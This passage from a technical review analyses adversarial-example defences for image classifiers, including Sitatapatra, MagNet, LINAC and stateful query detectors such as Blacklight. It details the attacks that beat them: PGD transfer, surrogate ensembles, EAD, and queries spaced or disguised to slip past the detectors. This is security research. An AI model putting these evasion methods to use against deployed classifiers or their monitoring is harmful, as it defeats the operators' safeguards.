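| Carlini-Wagner, step 0.5 | 10% | 11% | 67% | 29% | 15% | 21% | 96% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, step 1.0 | 11% | 14% | 92% | 7% | 13% | 12% | 96% | 3% |
| High confidence, step 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 99% | 1% | 10% | 16% | 99% | 1% |
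| High confidence, step 1.0 | 5% | 8% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 9% | 99% | 1% |

The design worked as intended on MCifarNet. DeepFool's small changes transferred easily between undefended networks but mostly failed to transfer between keyed ones. The high-confidence Carlini-Wagner images transferred almost every time, but the detector flagged nearly all of them. Results for the high-confidence attack were similar on the CIFAR-100 network, where the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the successful images.

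However, these high-confidence images were heavily distorted. On MCifarNet, the attack with step 0.5 moved the image by an L2 distance of 17.4. Spread over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a typical change of about 0.31 per value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), enough for anyone looking at the picture to see the noise.

An attacker may not need such large changes. The κ = 30 attack that Ravikumar and colleagues ran usually transferred between ordinary networks at an L2 distance of about 1. Keyed networks may require larger changes, and the two confidence settings are not equivalent. But steps of 0.5 and 1.0 are very coarse for pixel values between 0 and 1, so a finer search would probably have found smaller changes that transferred. The 99% detection rate therefore shows that the alarm catches very large changes, but not how often it would catch a well-tuned high-confidence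 attack.

### Attacks that got past both layers

FGSM gives the clearest test of whether the alarm goes off before a change is large enough to transfer, because Shumailov and colleagues increased its size in stages:

| FGSM size, ε | MCifarNet: misclassified | Flagged | Undetected success | ResNet18: misclassified | Flagged | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 61% | 2% | 60% | 41% | 1% | 40% |
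| 0.05 | 67% | 2% | 66% | 55% | 1% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 3% | 73% | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.15 | 83% | 18% | 68% | 76% | 93% | 5% |
| 0.35 | 86% | 86% | 12% | 86% | 92% | 7% |

On ResNet18 the alarm becomes effective between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, by which point most of the images already fool the target. On MCifarNet this happens only between 0.15 and 0.35. Over a wide range below those sizes, FGSM transfers well and the detector rarely responds. An attacker who tried a few sizes would soon find this range, and FGSM needs the least computation of the attacks in the study.

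PGD succeeded with even smaller changes. After 50 steps on the source, its images cut the target's accuracy to 42% on MCifarNet and 61% on ResNet18. The detector flagged 1.8% of the successful images on MCifarNet and 0.3% on ResNet18, which gives undetected success rates of 57% and 39%. Subtracting the networks' errors on clean images leaves about 47% and 33% that the attack caused. Even if the detection rates were shares of all the images rather than the successful ones, at least 56% and 38% would still be both misclassified and unflagged.

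The PGD images were much closer to the originals than the ones the alarm caught. On MCifarNet the L2 distance was 0.76, less than a twentieth of the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner distance, and the largest change to any value was about 0.02. PGD didn't beat the defence everywhere, since on LeNet5 it reduced the source's accuracy to zero but the target still classified 98% of the images correctly.

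The attacker also did not need to extract the source network's parameters. In a second set of tests, Shumailov and colleagues estimated each gradient by changing one input value at a time and observing how the output changed. PGD worked almost as well this way, leaving the target with 44% accuracy on MCifarNet and 63% on ResNet18, and the detector flagged under 2% of the successful images on both. The method is slow because one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes at least 3,072 queries, so 50 steps take more than 150,000. At one query per second, attacking one image takes about two days, which is still practical for someone who owns the home camera.

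Shumailov and colleagues report "above 95% detection of all adversarial samples" on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10. Their results support this only for the four Carlini-Wagner settings, where detection ranged from 95.5% to 98.7%. Detection was 91% for the largest FGSM attack (ε = 0.6), 7% to 8% for DeepFool, and under 1% for FGSM at ε = 0.02. That version of the paper leaves out PGD, and its average detection rate over all nine settings is 55.5%.

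The Sitatapatra paper also reports that the detector usually identifies attacks that reduce the target's accuracy to a low level. This is true of the Carlini-Wagner attacks but not of moderate FGSM. At ε = 0.06, the target's accuracy was 31% on MCifarNet and 35% on ResNet18, but the detector flagged only 1% and 4% of the misclassified images, respectively.

The paper has no PGD results for undefended networks, so it is hard to tell how much the defence reduced PGD's transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues found that about 90% of successful PGD attacks transferred between ordinary ResNet18 networks, whereas Sitatapatra's ResNet18 target misclassified only 39% of the images. Sitatapatra may therefore have stopped many PGD attacks from transferring, but the two studies trained their networks differently and used different PGD settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

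### What the guard adds

The paper's three-way comparison on LeNet5 (no defence, detector only, both modules) is also possible for MCifarNet from the published results. (One caption labels the detector-only version "Guard only", but the accompanying text describes it as the polynomial method, and its results include detection rates, which a guard cannot produce.)

The high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack with step 0.5 shows the trade-off on LeNet5. The gap between source and target accuracy was 12 points without a defence, 57.5 with the detector alone and 25 with both modules. Adding the guard to the detector raised the detection rate from 2% to 16%, but the target's accuracy fell from 64% to 30%. The extra alarms did not make up for the extra errors, so the undetected success rate rose from 35% to 59%.

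The next table gives the undetected success rate for the three versions of each network. Without a detector, this rate is the share of images that the target misclassified.

| Attack | LeNet5: no defence | Detector only | Both | MCifarNet: no defence | Detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.06 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 89% | 80% | 68% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.6 | 96% | 86% | 68% | 92% | 19% | 15% |
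| DeepFool, 50 steps | 8% | 1% | 1% | 73% | 30% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, step 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 6% | 90% | 10% | 29% |
| Carlini-Wagner, step 1.0 | 39% | 8% | 19% | 89% | 10% | 7% |
| High confidence, step 0.5 | 84% | 35% | 59% | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| High confidence, step 1.0 | 94% | 50% | 65% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit, including much of the resistance to transfer, came from the detector. Against DeepFool on MCifarNet, training with the detector's penalty raised the target's accuracy from 27% to 70%, and the guard added another 7 points. The penalty seems to provide much of the protection expected from the guard.

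The guard's own effect is inconsistent. On LeNet5 it made all four Carlini-Wagner results worse and clearly helped only against the largest FGSM attack. On MCifarNet it helped against FGSM and DeepFool, but nearly tripled the undetected success rate of one Carlini-Wagner attack, mainly because detection fell from 89% to 67%. Some of this may be chance, since the tables give one result per setting and don't show how much it would vary if Shumailov and colleagues retrained the networks.

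The paper lacks a guard-only network. It also lacks a control in which two networks have the same key but different random starting values, so it is unclear whether the difference between keys blocks any attacks or whether the added modules make every network harder to fool with adversarial images made using another network.

The guard is supposed to make the gradients of different networks point in different directions, which could be checked more directly by measuring the angle between them. Zhang and colleagues did this for the copies in their own defence, calculating the loss gradient in two networks on the same images. They found that the gradients of ordinary networks trained with different random values still pointed in fairly similar directions on average. The same measurement on pairs of Sitatapatra networks would show whether changing the guard's key moves the gradients further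 apart, but Shumailov and colleagues do not report it.

In one case the complete defence did worse than no defence. On DeepFool images, an undefended ResNet18 target had 88% accuracy and a defended one had 77%. This is probably because the defended source was harder to fool. DeepFool needed an average L2 distance of 0.87 to change its label, compared with 0.16 for the undefended source. The larger changes transferred more often but were still too small for the detector, which flagged only 8% of the successful images. The clean accuracy figures are in doubt, so lower clean accuracy in the defended target could also explain part of the drop.

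The detector performed poorly on LeNet5. With both modules in place, FGSM at ε = 0.35 made the target misclassify 69% of the images, and the detector flagged none of them. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this to the network's small number of channels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Taboo Trap flagged 88% of successful FGSM images on LeNet5 at ε = 0.1. The attacks in the Taboo Trap test were aimed directly at the network under test, which may have disturbed its activations more. The Sitatapatra target also had a loose key, with a ceiling of 10.9. A stricter key might have caught more, but it would have made training harder.

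### Attacks that remain untested

None of the attackers in these experiments tried to avoid the alarm. An attacker who did could search for images that fool his own network while keeping its activations low, by adding a penalty for every activation that breaks its key. That wouldn't guarantee that the images avoid the target's alarm, since the target's activations may behave differently. But the PGD images escaped the detector almost completely without any such effort, so an attacker could start from PGD and enlarge the changes until the alarm began to go off.

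There appears to be no published attack on Sitatapatra and no independent replication of its results. In the closest work, *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme extracted secret key bits from a related keyed network with what they call "relatively limited effort". Their target was apparently the Taboo Trap, which appears on the study's code page, UIBK Security & Privacy Lab's *cnn keyleakage*. They had white-box access, so the result suggests that someone with a home camera could recover that camera's key, and with it the information needed to calculate when its alarm will go off. It doesn't show that he could recover the bank's key.

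Every Sitatapatra test used a single source network, so the results don't cover an attacker who owns cameras from several families. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, tested that kind of attacker against the defence that plants different bumps and holes in each buyer's copy. They used several copies at once to build adversarial CIFAR-10 images, then tried them on another copy. The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies the attacker held.

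They traced the rise by measuring how much of each attack's effect came from the planted bumps and how much from the original network underneath. Most attacks worked mainly through the bumps when the attacker had one copy, but the bumps' influence had begun to weaken with eight. To counter this, they varied the strength of the bumps with the input's distance from the boundary between classes, so that the bumps were strongest both very close to the boundary and far from it. With that change, the success rate levelled off at about 15% however many copies the attacker used.

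The increase might be slower for Sitatapatra because its networks don't derive from a common original. But they learn the same task from the same data, and an image that fools several of them at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one key.

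## MagNet: an earlier pair of layers, defeated by copying it

If a defence's design and training data are public, an attacker can train several surrogates himself instead of buying several devices. Carlini and Wagner did this in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), two years before Sitatapatra, and defeated MagNet, a two-layer defence, without knowing its secret parameters.

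Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) protects an existing image classifier without changing it. Meng and Chen assume that the attacker knows the classifier completely, so only the parts they add can be secret.

### Detectors and a reformer

Those added parts are autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Meng and Chen train them only on normal images. Their reasoning is that normal images fill a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that an autoencoder fitted to this region will reproduce a normal image well and an unusual one badly. The first kind of detector therefore measures the reconstruction error,

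E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output and p sets the measure of distance. With p = 2 this is the L2 distance, and with p = 1 it is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. The detector flags an image if the error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender picks a false positive rate and finds the error that only that share of normal images exceeds, so no adversarial examples are needed.

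Some attacks leave only a small reconstruction error. For these, a second kind of detector runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction, and compares the two sets of class probabilities, P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

This quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they separate. When the classifier is very confident, the divergence can stay small even if the raw scores change a lot. Suppose there are two classes, with raw scores of 20 and 5 for the image and 12 and 8 for its reconstruction. The first class's lead shrinks from 15 to 4, but its probability only falls from almost 100% to 98%, and the divergence is 0.006. MagNet divides the raw scores by a "temperature" before it computes the probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the first class's probabilities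 become 82% for the image and 60% for the reconstruction, and the divergence rises to 0.030.

If no detector flags the image, it passes to the reformer, which is another autoencoder. The classifier then labels the reformer's output instead of the original image. The reformer should turn an image just outside the normal region into a similar image inside it, removing most of the attack.

Meng and Chen count an adversarial image as handled correctly if a detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly after reforming, so subtracting their accuracy figures from 100% gives the undetected success rate. They first tested attackers who knew nothing of MagNet and built their images against the classifier alone. On MNIST, the undetected success rate was below 1% for nine of the ten attacks and 8% for the other. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from zero to 24%. The highest rate came from a many-step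 version of FGSM limited to a small L2 distance of 0.25. Doubling that distance cut the rate to 17%.

### How each part covers for the other

The Carlini-Wagner attack best shows how the detectors and the reformer complement each other, because its confidence setting κ controls how much the attack changes the image. Meng and Chen varied κ from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. At low settings, the detectors missed many images, but the reformer usually restored the right answer. At high settings, the reformer failed and the detectors caught the images. Overall accuracy dipped at the settings in between, which Meng and Chen call a "window of opportunity" for the attacker, but it stayed above 80%, so fewer than one image in five got past both defences.

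This is the same weak middle range that FGSM exposed in Sitatapatra, though MagNet's was much narrower in these tests. The comparison somewhat favours MagNet, because its attacker worked from an undefended classifier, while Sitatapatra's attacker worked from a network with the defence built in.

### What the order changes

Shumailov and colleagues describe Sitatapatra's detector as a "second line of defence" behind the guard. MagNet puts the alarm first and the correction second. If both parts receive the same original image, their order doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds undetected, because the attack must still evade every detector and fool the classifier after reforming. The order would matter if MagNet reformed the image and then checked the result, because the autoencoder would already have removed much of the evidence.

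Because the alarm comes first, MagNet rejects some images the classifier would have labelled correctly. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. In a separate test with slightly different autoencoders and no detectors, it fell only to about 89%. False alarms probably explain most of the difference between the two results, since the three CIFAR-10 detectors had target false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 1%.

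A later design, *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), denoises inputs that trigger the alarm and then classifies them, instead of rejecting them. It compares each batch of images statistically with a clean reference batch and sends batches that look normal straight to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, denoising every batch gave 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 71.8% under an adaptive attack with changes of up to 8/255. Adding the detector raised clean accuracy to 94.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 67.5%.

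That loss is to be expected, because an image that evades MagNet's detectors still goes through the reformer, whereas a batch that evades DDAD's detector reaches an unprotected classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, raising DDAD's detection threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 cut accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 0.5%. Because DDAD's protection depends entirely on its detector, it is odd to think of it as two layers.

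It may still be the right choice where correction does real damage. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a defence for a classifier that recognises fake speech by subtle traces of synthesis, which heavy cleaning can erase. The defence cleans each recording lightly and measures how far the classifier's score moves, much as MagNet's second kind of detector does. It cleans a recording more heavily only if the score moves a lot. Kayhan and Yan report that the defence remains effective against an attacker who knows about it.

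### A random autoencoder as the key

MagNet does not withstand a white-box attacker, as Meng and Chen acknowledge. The reformer and the classifier together are a larger classifier, and when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on that combination, it succeeded on every image. So they aimed for security against a grey-box attacker, who knows everything except the parameters of the autoencoders. They proposed training a large collection of autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or each image. This choice serves as a kind of key, whereas Sitatapatra's key is fixed when the network is trained.

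For this to work, an attack on one autoencoder must fail on the others. Meng and Chen trained eight together with the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and m(x) is the average of the eight outputs. The first sum penalises poor reconstruction. The second rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average, and α, which they set to 0.2, controls how much that counts. The two aims conflict. Every autoencoder has to return something close to x, so their outputs can differ from one another only by as much as they are allowed to be wrong.

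The results still looked good. When the attacker and the defender used the same autoencoder, accuracy was essentially zero. When they used different ones, it was between 90% and 94%. When the defender chose at random among the eight, it was 80% to 82%, which is the basis for the paper's claim to have raised accuracy from 0 to 80%.

That 80% accuracy depends mostly on the number of autoencoders in the collection. The defender picks the attacker's autoencoder one time in eight and fails. Accuracy averages about 92.5% the other seven times, which makes the overall accuracy about 81%. A collection of 100 autoencoders, each no better than these, would have scored about 92%.

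The 92.5% figure is more important, but the test was too easy to support it. Meng and Chen removed the detectors because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack handles only one network. They then set κ to 0, arguing that stronger images would be unfair to a MagNet without detectors. But Ravikumar and colleagues' measurements showed that images made at κ = 0 seldom transfer even between ordinary networks. Meng and Chen also didn't test autoencoders trained without the diversity term for comparison, so it's unclear whether that term helped.

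Picking a new autoencoder for every image also lets an attacker try again with the same input, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomised defence labels an input correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ, while a fixed defence gives the same answer every time. In Meng and Chen's test, the attacker's image defeated one autoencoder in eight, so sending it six times would give a better than even chance of reaching that autoencoder. Choosing one autoencoder per device would prevent this, but the image would then work every time on one device in eight.

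### Attacking with 32 copies

Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 16 autoencoders and trained 32 different ones for the attacker. They then searched for a single image that would beat all 32, in the expectation that it would also beat the 16 they had not used. Writing Rⱼ for the attacker's reformers and Dⱼ for his detectors, they minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

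ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x.

The second, ℓ_c, is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss, with Z, t and κ as before, applied once for each reformer. A reformer's contribution stops falling once the wrong class t leads by κ. Suppose κ is 1 and class t leads by 1.5 after one reformer, leads by 0.4 after another, and trails by 0.2 after a third. The contributions are −1, −0.4 and 0.2. Widening the first lead would not lower the loss, so the search works on the other two.

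The third term, ℓ_d, adds up how far each detector's reading exceeds its threshold τⱼ. A reading below the threshold contributes zero, so the term penalizes an input only if it sets off an alarm. The weights c and d balance the three aims, and Carlini and Wagner found both by binary search.

Carlini and Wagner also allowed for differences between their copies and the real defence. They set κ to 1, so that the wrong class had to win clearly, and chose detector thresholds that would flag 1% of normal images, which is stricter than the 0.1% they assumed for the defender. The 0.1% matches Meng and Chen's setting for MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen had used 0.5% and 1%. If Carlini and Wagner applied 0.1% there too, they attacked a somewhat more lenient MagNet than the published one.

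| Dataset | Success without MagNet | Mean L2 distance | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.64 | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.45 |

Each attack had to produce a particular wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong class. MagNet's only protection was to force the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. A distance of 0.45 on a CIFAR-10 image means a typical change of about 0.008 per value, or about two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The Carlini-Wagner images that Sitatapatra's alarm reliably detected had distances of 10 or more.

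Meng and Chen reported 92.5% accuracy when the attacker was unfamiliar with the autoencoders, but Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to zero. The attack's extra margin and its use of many autoencoders at once probably both contributed to the difference, but Carlini and Wagner did not test them separately. They also did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and they expect that tuning would make the changes to the inputs even smaller.

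Choosing from many possible autoencoders gave no protection either. Two MagNet autoencoders with quite different parameters return nearly the same picture, because both learned to reproduce their input, whereas decrypting with the wrong cryptographic key yields nonsense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns more generally that even an exponentially large set of random choices may not make attacks much harder, since an example that works across a moderate number of them often works on new ones.

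The attacker's copies don't need to be trained on the defender's data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had split the training images in half, using one half to train the defender's model and the other to train the attacker's copy. Their attack on a detector by Grosse and colleagues succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for unprotected models.

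A reformer can even increase the distortion an attack causes. Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence whose reformer learns from adversarial examples, this time with white-box access. The reformed images were about a third further from the originals than the adversarial images had been, and faint lines drawn by the attack became more pronounced.

### An attack that takes no account of MagNet

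Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew that MagNet was in place. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested an attacker who did not. This attacker built images against the undefended classifier, and the images were then sent to MagNet. Meng and Chen had reported their best results in this setting.

The difference was in the attack. The elastic-net attack (EAD) takes the Carlini-Wagner objective and adds a penalty of β times the L1 distance. Each step of the search cancels any change to a pixel that is smaller than β and shrinks larger changes by β. If β is 0.01, proposed changes of 0.03, 0.004 and −0.02 become 0.02, 0 and −0.01. As a result, the attack changes only the pixels that matter most.

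On MNIST, 90% of the EAD images got past MagNet at the best settings, compared with 10% for the plain Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 80% and 52%. The most successful EAD images on CIFAR-10 had a lower L1 distance than the plain attack's images, but their L2 distance was 0.81, more than six times as large. They also had a larger L2 distance than Carlini and Wagner's 32-copy images and succeeded less often, so knowing about the defence still helps an attacker.

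Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the strong results in the MagNet paper, even with advice from Meng on the training. In their tests, the plain attack succeeded 52% of the time on CIFAR-10, while Meng and Chen's results imply at most 20%. The absolute figures are therefore uncertain, but both attacks faced the same retrained MagNet, and EAD beat it much more often than the plain attack did.

Strengthening MagNet only partly helped. Adding two divergence detectors to the MNIST version, which had none, cut EAD's best success rate from 90% to 56% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.8%. Widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 stopped more of the plain attacks but raised EAD's success rate to 94% on both datasets. A wider autoencoder copies its input more faithfully, perhaps including a few strong alterations.

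EAD worked best at confidence settings between 10 and 20, where the reformer begins to fail but the detectors do not yet respond. The dip in accuracy that Meng and Chen had measured was specific to one attack, and EAD made it much larger by spreading the same effort differently across the pixels.

### When copies behave alike

Secret parameters protect a defence only if different parameters make it behave differently. MagNet's autoencoders all learned one task from one set of images, so the attacker's 32 were good substitutes for the defender's 16. Sometimes a shared principle is enough for attacks to transfer. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested attacks on three detectors that use an autoencoder's reconstruction error to tell generated images from real ones. Attacks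 transferred from one detector to another, and the paper attributes this to the principle all three share.

A secret can protect a classifier better than MagNet's did. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) built a defence called LINAC that re-encodes each image before classification. It trains a tiny network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, starting from a secret 64-bit seed, and passes that network's internal activations to the classifier. The classifier was correct on 93% of CIFAR-10 images with the right seed but averaged about 30% across 100,000 random seeds, so the encoding does depend on the seed. When Rusu and colleagues trained ten copies of the defended classifier with seeds of the attacker's choosing and combined every attack built on them, the original still labelled 76% of the images correctly.

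Attacks from a wider range of models, including some hardened by training on adversarial examples, worked better than copying, bringing accuracy down to 37%. Rusu and colleagues then devised a bypass that needs no copy of the secret encoding. The attacker in their threat model knows the classifier's weights and can therefore train a substitute for the encoding until the classifier gives correct answers on its output, and then attack through the substitute. This cut LINAC's accuracy to 35% and that of an earlier keyed defence, which shuffles pixels in a secret order, to 0%.

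The bypass would not work directly on Sitatapatra's bank camera, because its weights are secret. The 32-copy attack might work, and the vendor's separate families of cameras would not prevent it, because the attacker could train dozens of keyed networks without buying a camera.

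## Watching for repeated queries while training against transfer

An attacker who trains his own copies of a network prepares his attack where the defender can't see it. But if a company runs its classifier as an online service, an attacker may instead send it one slightly altered image after another and use the answers to work towards an adversarial example. These queries leave a record on the company's servers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, use this record to catch the attack while it is in progress.

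Chen and colleagues use a separate layer against each type of black-box attack. A detector searches each user's past queries for signs that someone is building an adversarial example. It can't recognise an attack transferred from a surrogate model, because the attacker may submit only one image, so the second layer is a classifier trained to resist transfer. They trained theirs with ensemble adversarial training and named Sitatapatra as another candidate.

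### How the detector works

An attacker who sees only the service's labels has to test many points near an image to learn which changes bring it closer to a wrong answer. The detector looks for these clusters of similar queries:

1. A small network, the similarity encoder, turns each incoming image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the user's stored history and averages their distances from the new one.
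3. It raises the alarm if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if a user sent them in random order.
4. The service cancels the account and clears the stored queries.

Plain pixel distance would be easy to evade, since a slight shift or rotation changes many pixels at once. The encoder therefore learns to give an image and its altered versions similar codes. Its training loss is

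L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

where eᵢ and eₚ are the codes of an image and an altered version of it, and eⱼ and eₙ are the codes of two unrelated images. The first term pulls the matching pair together. The second pushes the unrelated pair apart until their distance reaches m. Chen and colleagues set m² to 10, so unrelated images at a squared distance of 4 add a penalty of 6, and those at 12 add nothing.

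They measured the detector by the number of alarms before an attack succeeded, since each alarm costs the attacker an account:

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Average alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates gradients | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack, which follows the edge between classes | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Surrogate trained on the service's answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

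The first two rows show one alarm for every 51 queries. The alarm can't sound any earlier, because it needs 50 earlier queries to compare with. The detector could hardly have done better against them, but its protection depended on the attacks needing thousands of queries.

In the third row, an autoencoder altered each query so that it looked different to the detector but usually kept its label. This lengthened the interval between alarms to about 138 queries. Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of an attack by someone who knows when the alarm is about to sound and first flushes the 10,000-query history with unrelated images. Avoiding 97 alarms this way would cost about $1,500 in service fees, compared with $20 for an attack on an unprotected service.

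All this assumes that the service returns only labels. If it returns probabilities, an attacker can query two points far from the image and extrapolate back to it, because networks are often nearly linear over short distances. Chen and colleagues found that this defeats their detector.

### Adding a classifier that resists transfer

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly by including them in its training data. If the network trains only on attacks against itself, it can overfit to them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adds examples built on other, fixed networks, in the hope that the network will also resist attacks built on surrogates the defender has never seen. Its tests counted the worst result from 20 attacks built on networks held out of training. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a version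 of FGSM that starts with a random step can still bypass this defense.

Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way and attacked it from a held-out surrogate, with changes of up to 0.05 per value. The table gives the error rate on clean images and the success rate of each attack:

| Images | Ordinary classifier | Ensemble-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| FGSM, any wrong class | 73.8% | 14.4% |
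| Carlini-Wagner, any wrong class | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, chosen class | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The transferred images caused only slightly more errors than clean ones, but errors on clean images almost doubled. The test also favored the defense, because the surrogate was a ResNet, like all three networks that supplied the training attacks, and those attacks were FGSM images with the same perturbation size as the test images. The transfer attacks did not include PGD, which had passed through Sitatapatra easily.

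The query detector worked as before on the new classifier, and the two layers didn't interfere with each other. The boundary attack still succeeded 95% of the time, after triggering an average of 391 alarms. The best version of NES succeeded 17% of the time, after an average of 442.

### From banning accounts to rejecting queries

Cancelling accounts deters an attacker only if new ones are expensive. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes they are cheap, so its detector compares each query with earlier ones from all users and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them.

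Blacklight has to compare every query with millions of others quickly, so it uses hashes, short codes that change completely when their input changes. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that small alterations usually disappear, and hashes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 of them as the image's fingerprint and rejects a query that shares more than 25 with an earlier fingerprint. It includes a secret random value in each hash, so an attacker can't calculate the fingerprint.

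Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five query attacks on four image tasks. It detected every attack, and when it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 69% of the boundary attack's queries and at least 96% of the other attacks' queries. The detector of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2%, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attackers evaded it. It flags so few because it clears its history after each alarm and then needs 50 more queries before it can raise another.

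In an appendix, Li and colleagues combined Blacklight with ensemble adversarial training. An attack using a surrogate model trained on the service's answers never succeeded, and Blacklight detected query attacks as well as it did without the adversarial training. They tested only one early surrogate attack, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

### What a rejection gives away

An attacker learns from each rejection that his last query was too similar to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues had considered this leak in their own detector and estimated that a ban reveals at most about 5.6 bits of information, so learning how the encoder works would probably take thousands of accounts. Blacklight made this information much easier to get, because it accepts or rejects every query and never closes the account.

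Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that an attacker needs to know roughly how different two queries must be for the service to accept both, but doesn't need to learn the encoder or the hashes. Their method estimates this difference from which queries the service accepts and rejects, then runs a standard attack with its queries spaced accordingly. If the service still rejects a query, the attack draws another.

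They adapted six attacks in this way. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the unmodified attacks never succeeded, and the adapted ones succeeded between 81% and 99% of the time. For every combination of detector and dataset in their main tests, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. Adapting NES raised its query count from 900 to about 1,540, which adds less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest cost increase they report was about $18.

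Part of the contrast arises because the unmodified attacks stopped at the first rejection. The SurFree attack's success rate rose from 0% to 79% when it drew a new query after each rejection, and adjusting the spacing added only two more points. The attacks that estimate gradients needed the spacing adjustment.

Better attacks defeated the older account-banning detector without being adapted to it. SurFree needed three accounts and Square needed two. Both succeed if the model outputs any wrong class, which is easier than forcing a chosen class, as Chen and colleagues' tests required. However, HopSkipJump forced a chosen class with 21 accounts.

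Feng and colleagues retuned Blacklight to reject pairs of queries that were less similar. False positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight ran alongside PIHA, another hash-based detector, attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

### Why a stricter threshold helps so little

The same six researchers also examined this trade-off mathematically. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, begin with a toy detector that rounds each value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one exactly. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each query. For an input with a single value, the detection rate α_det and the false positive rate α_fp satisfy

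α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β))) · (1 − α_fp)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression 2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)) is the chance that the noise moves the value by more than half a unit, which is enough to change the rounded result if the value started at a whole number.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of queries at β = 0.25, 69% at β = 0.5 and 39% at β = 1. Allowing 5% false positives at β = 0.5 raises the limit by about one percentage point. In this model, the attacker gains far more by spreading out queries than the defender can recover by accepting more false alarms.

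For an input with d values, the published formula raises the noise term to the power d. That gives the probability that every rounded value changes, but a single change is enough to evade this detector. The published upper limit on detection is therefore valid but much too high. With 100 values, β = 0.25 and 1% false positives, it is almost 100%, while the same argument with the correct probability gives about 2%. Blacklight avoids this drop in detection by accepting partial matches.

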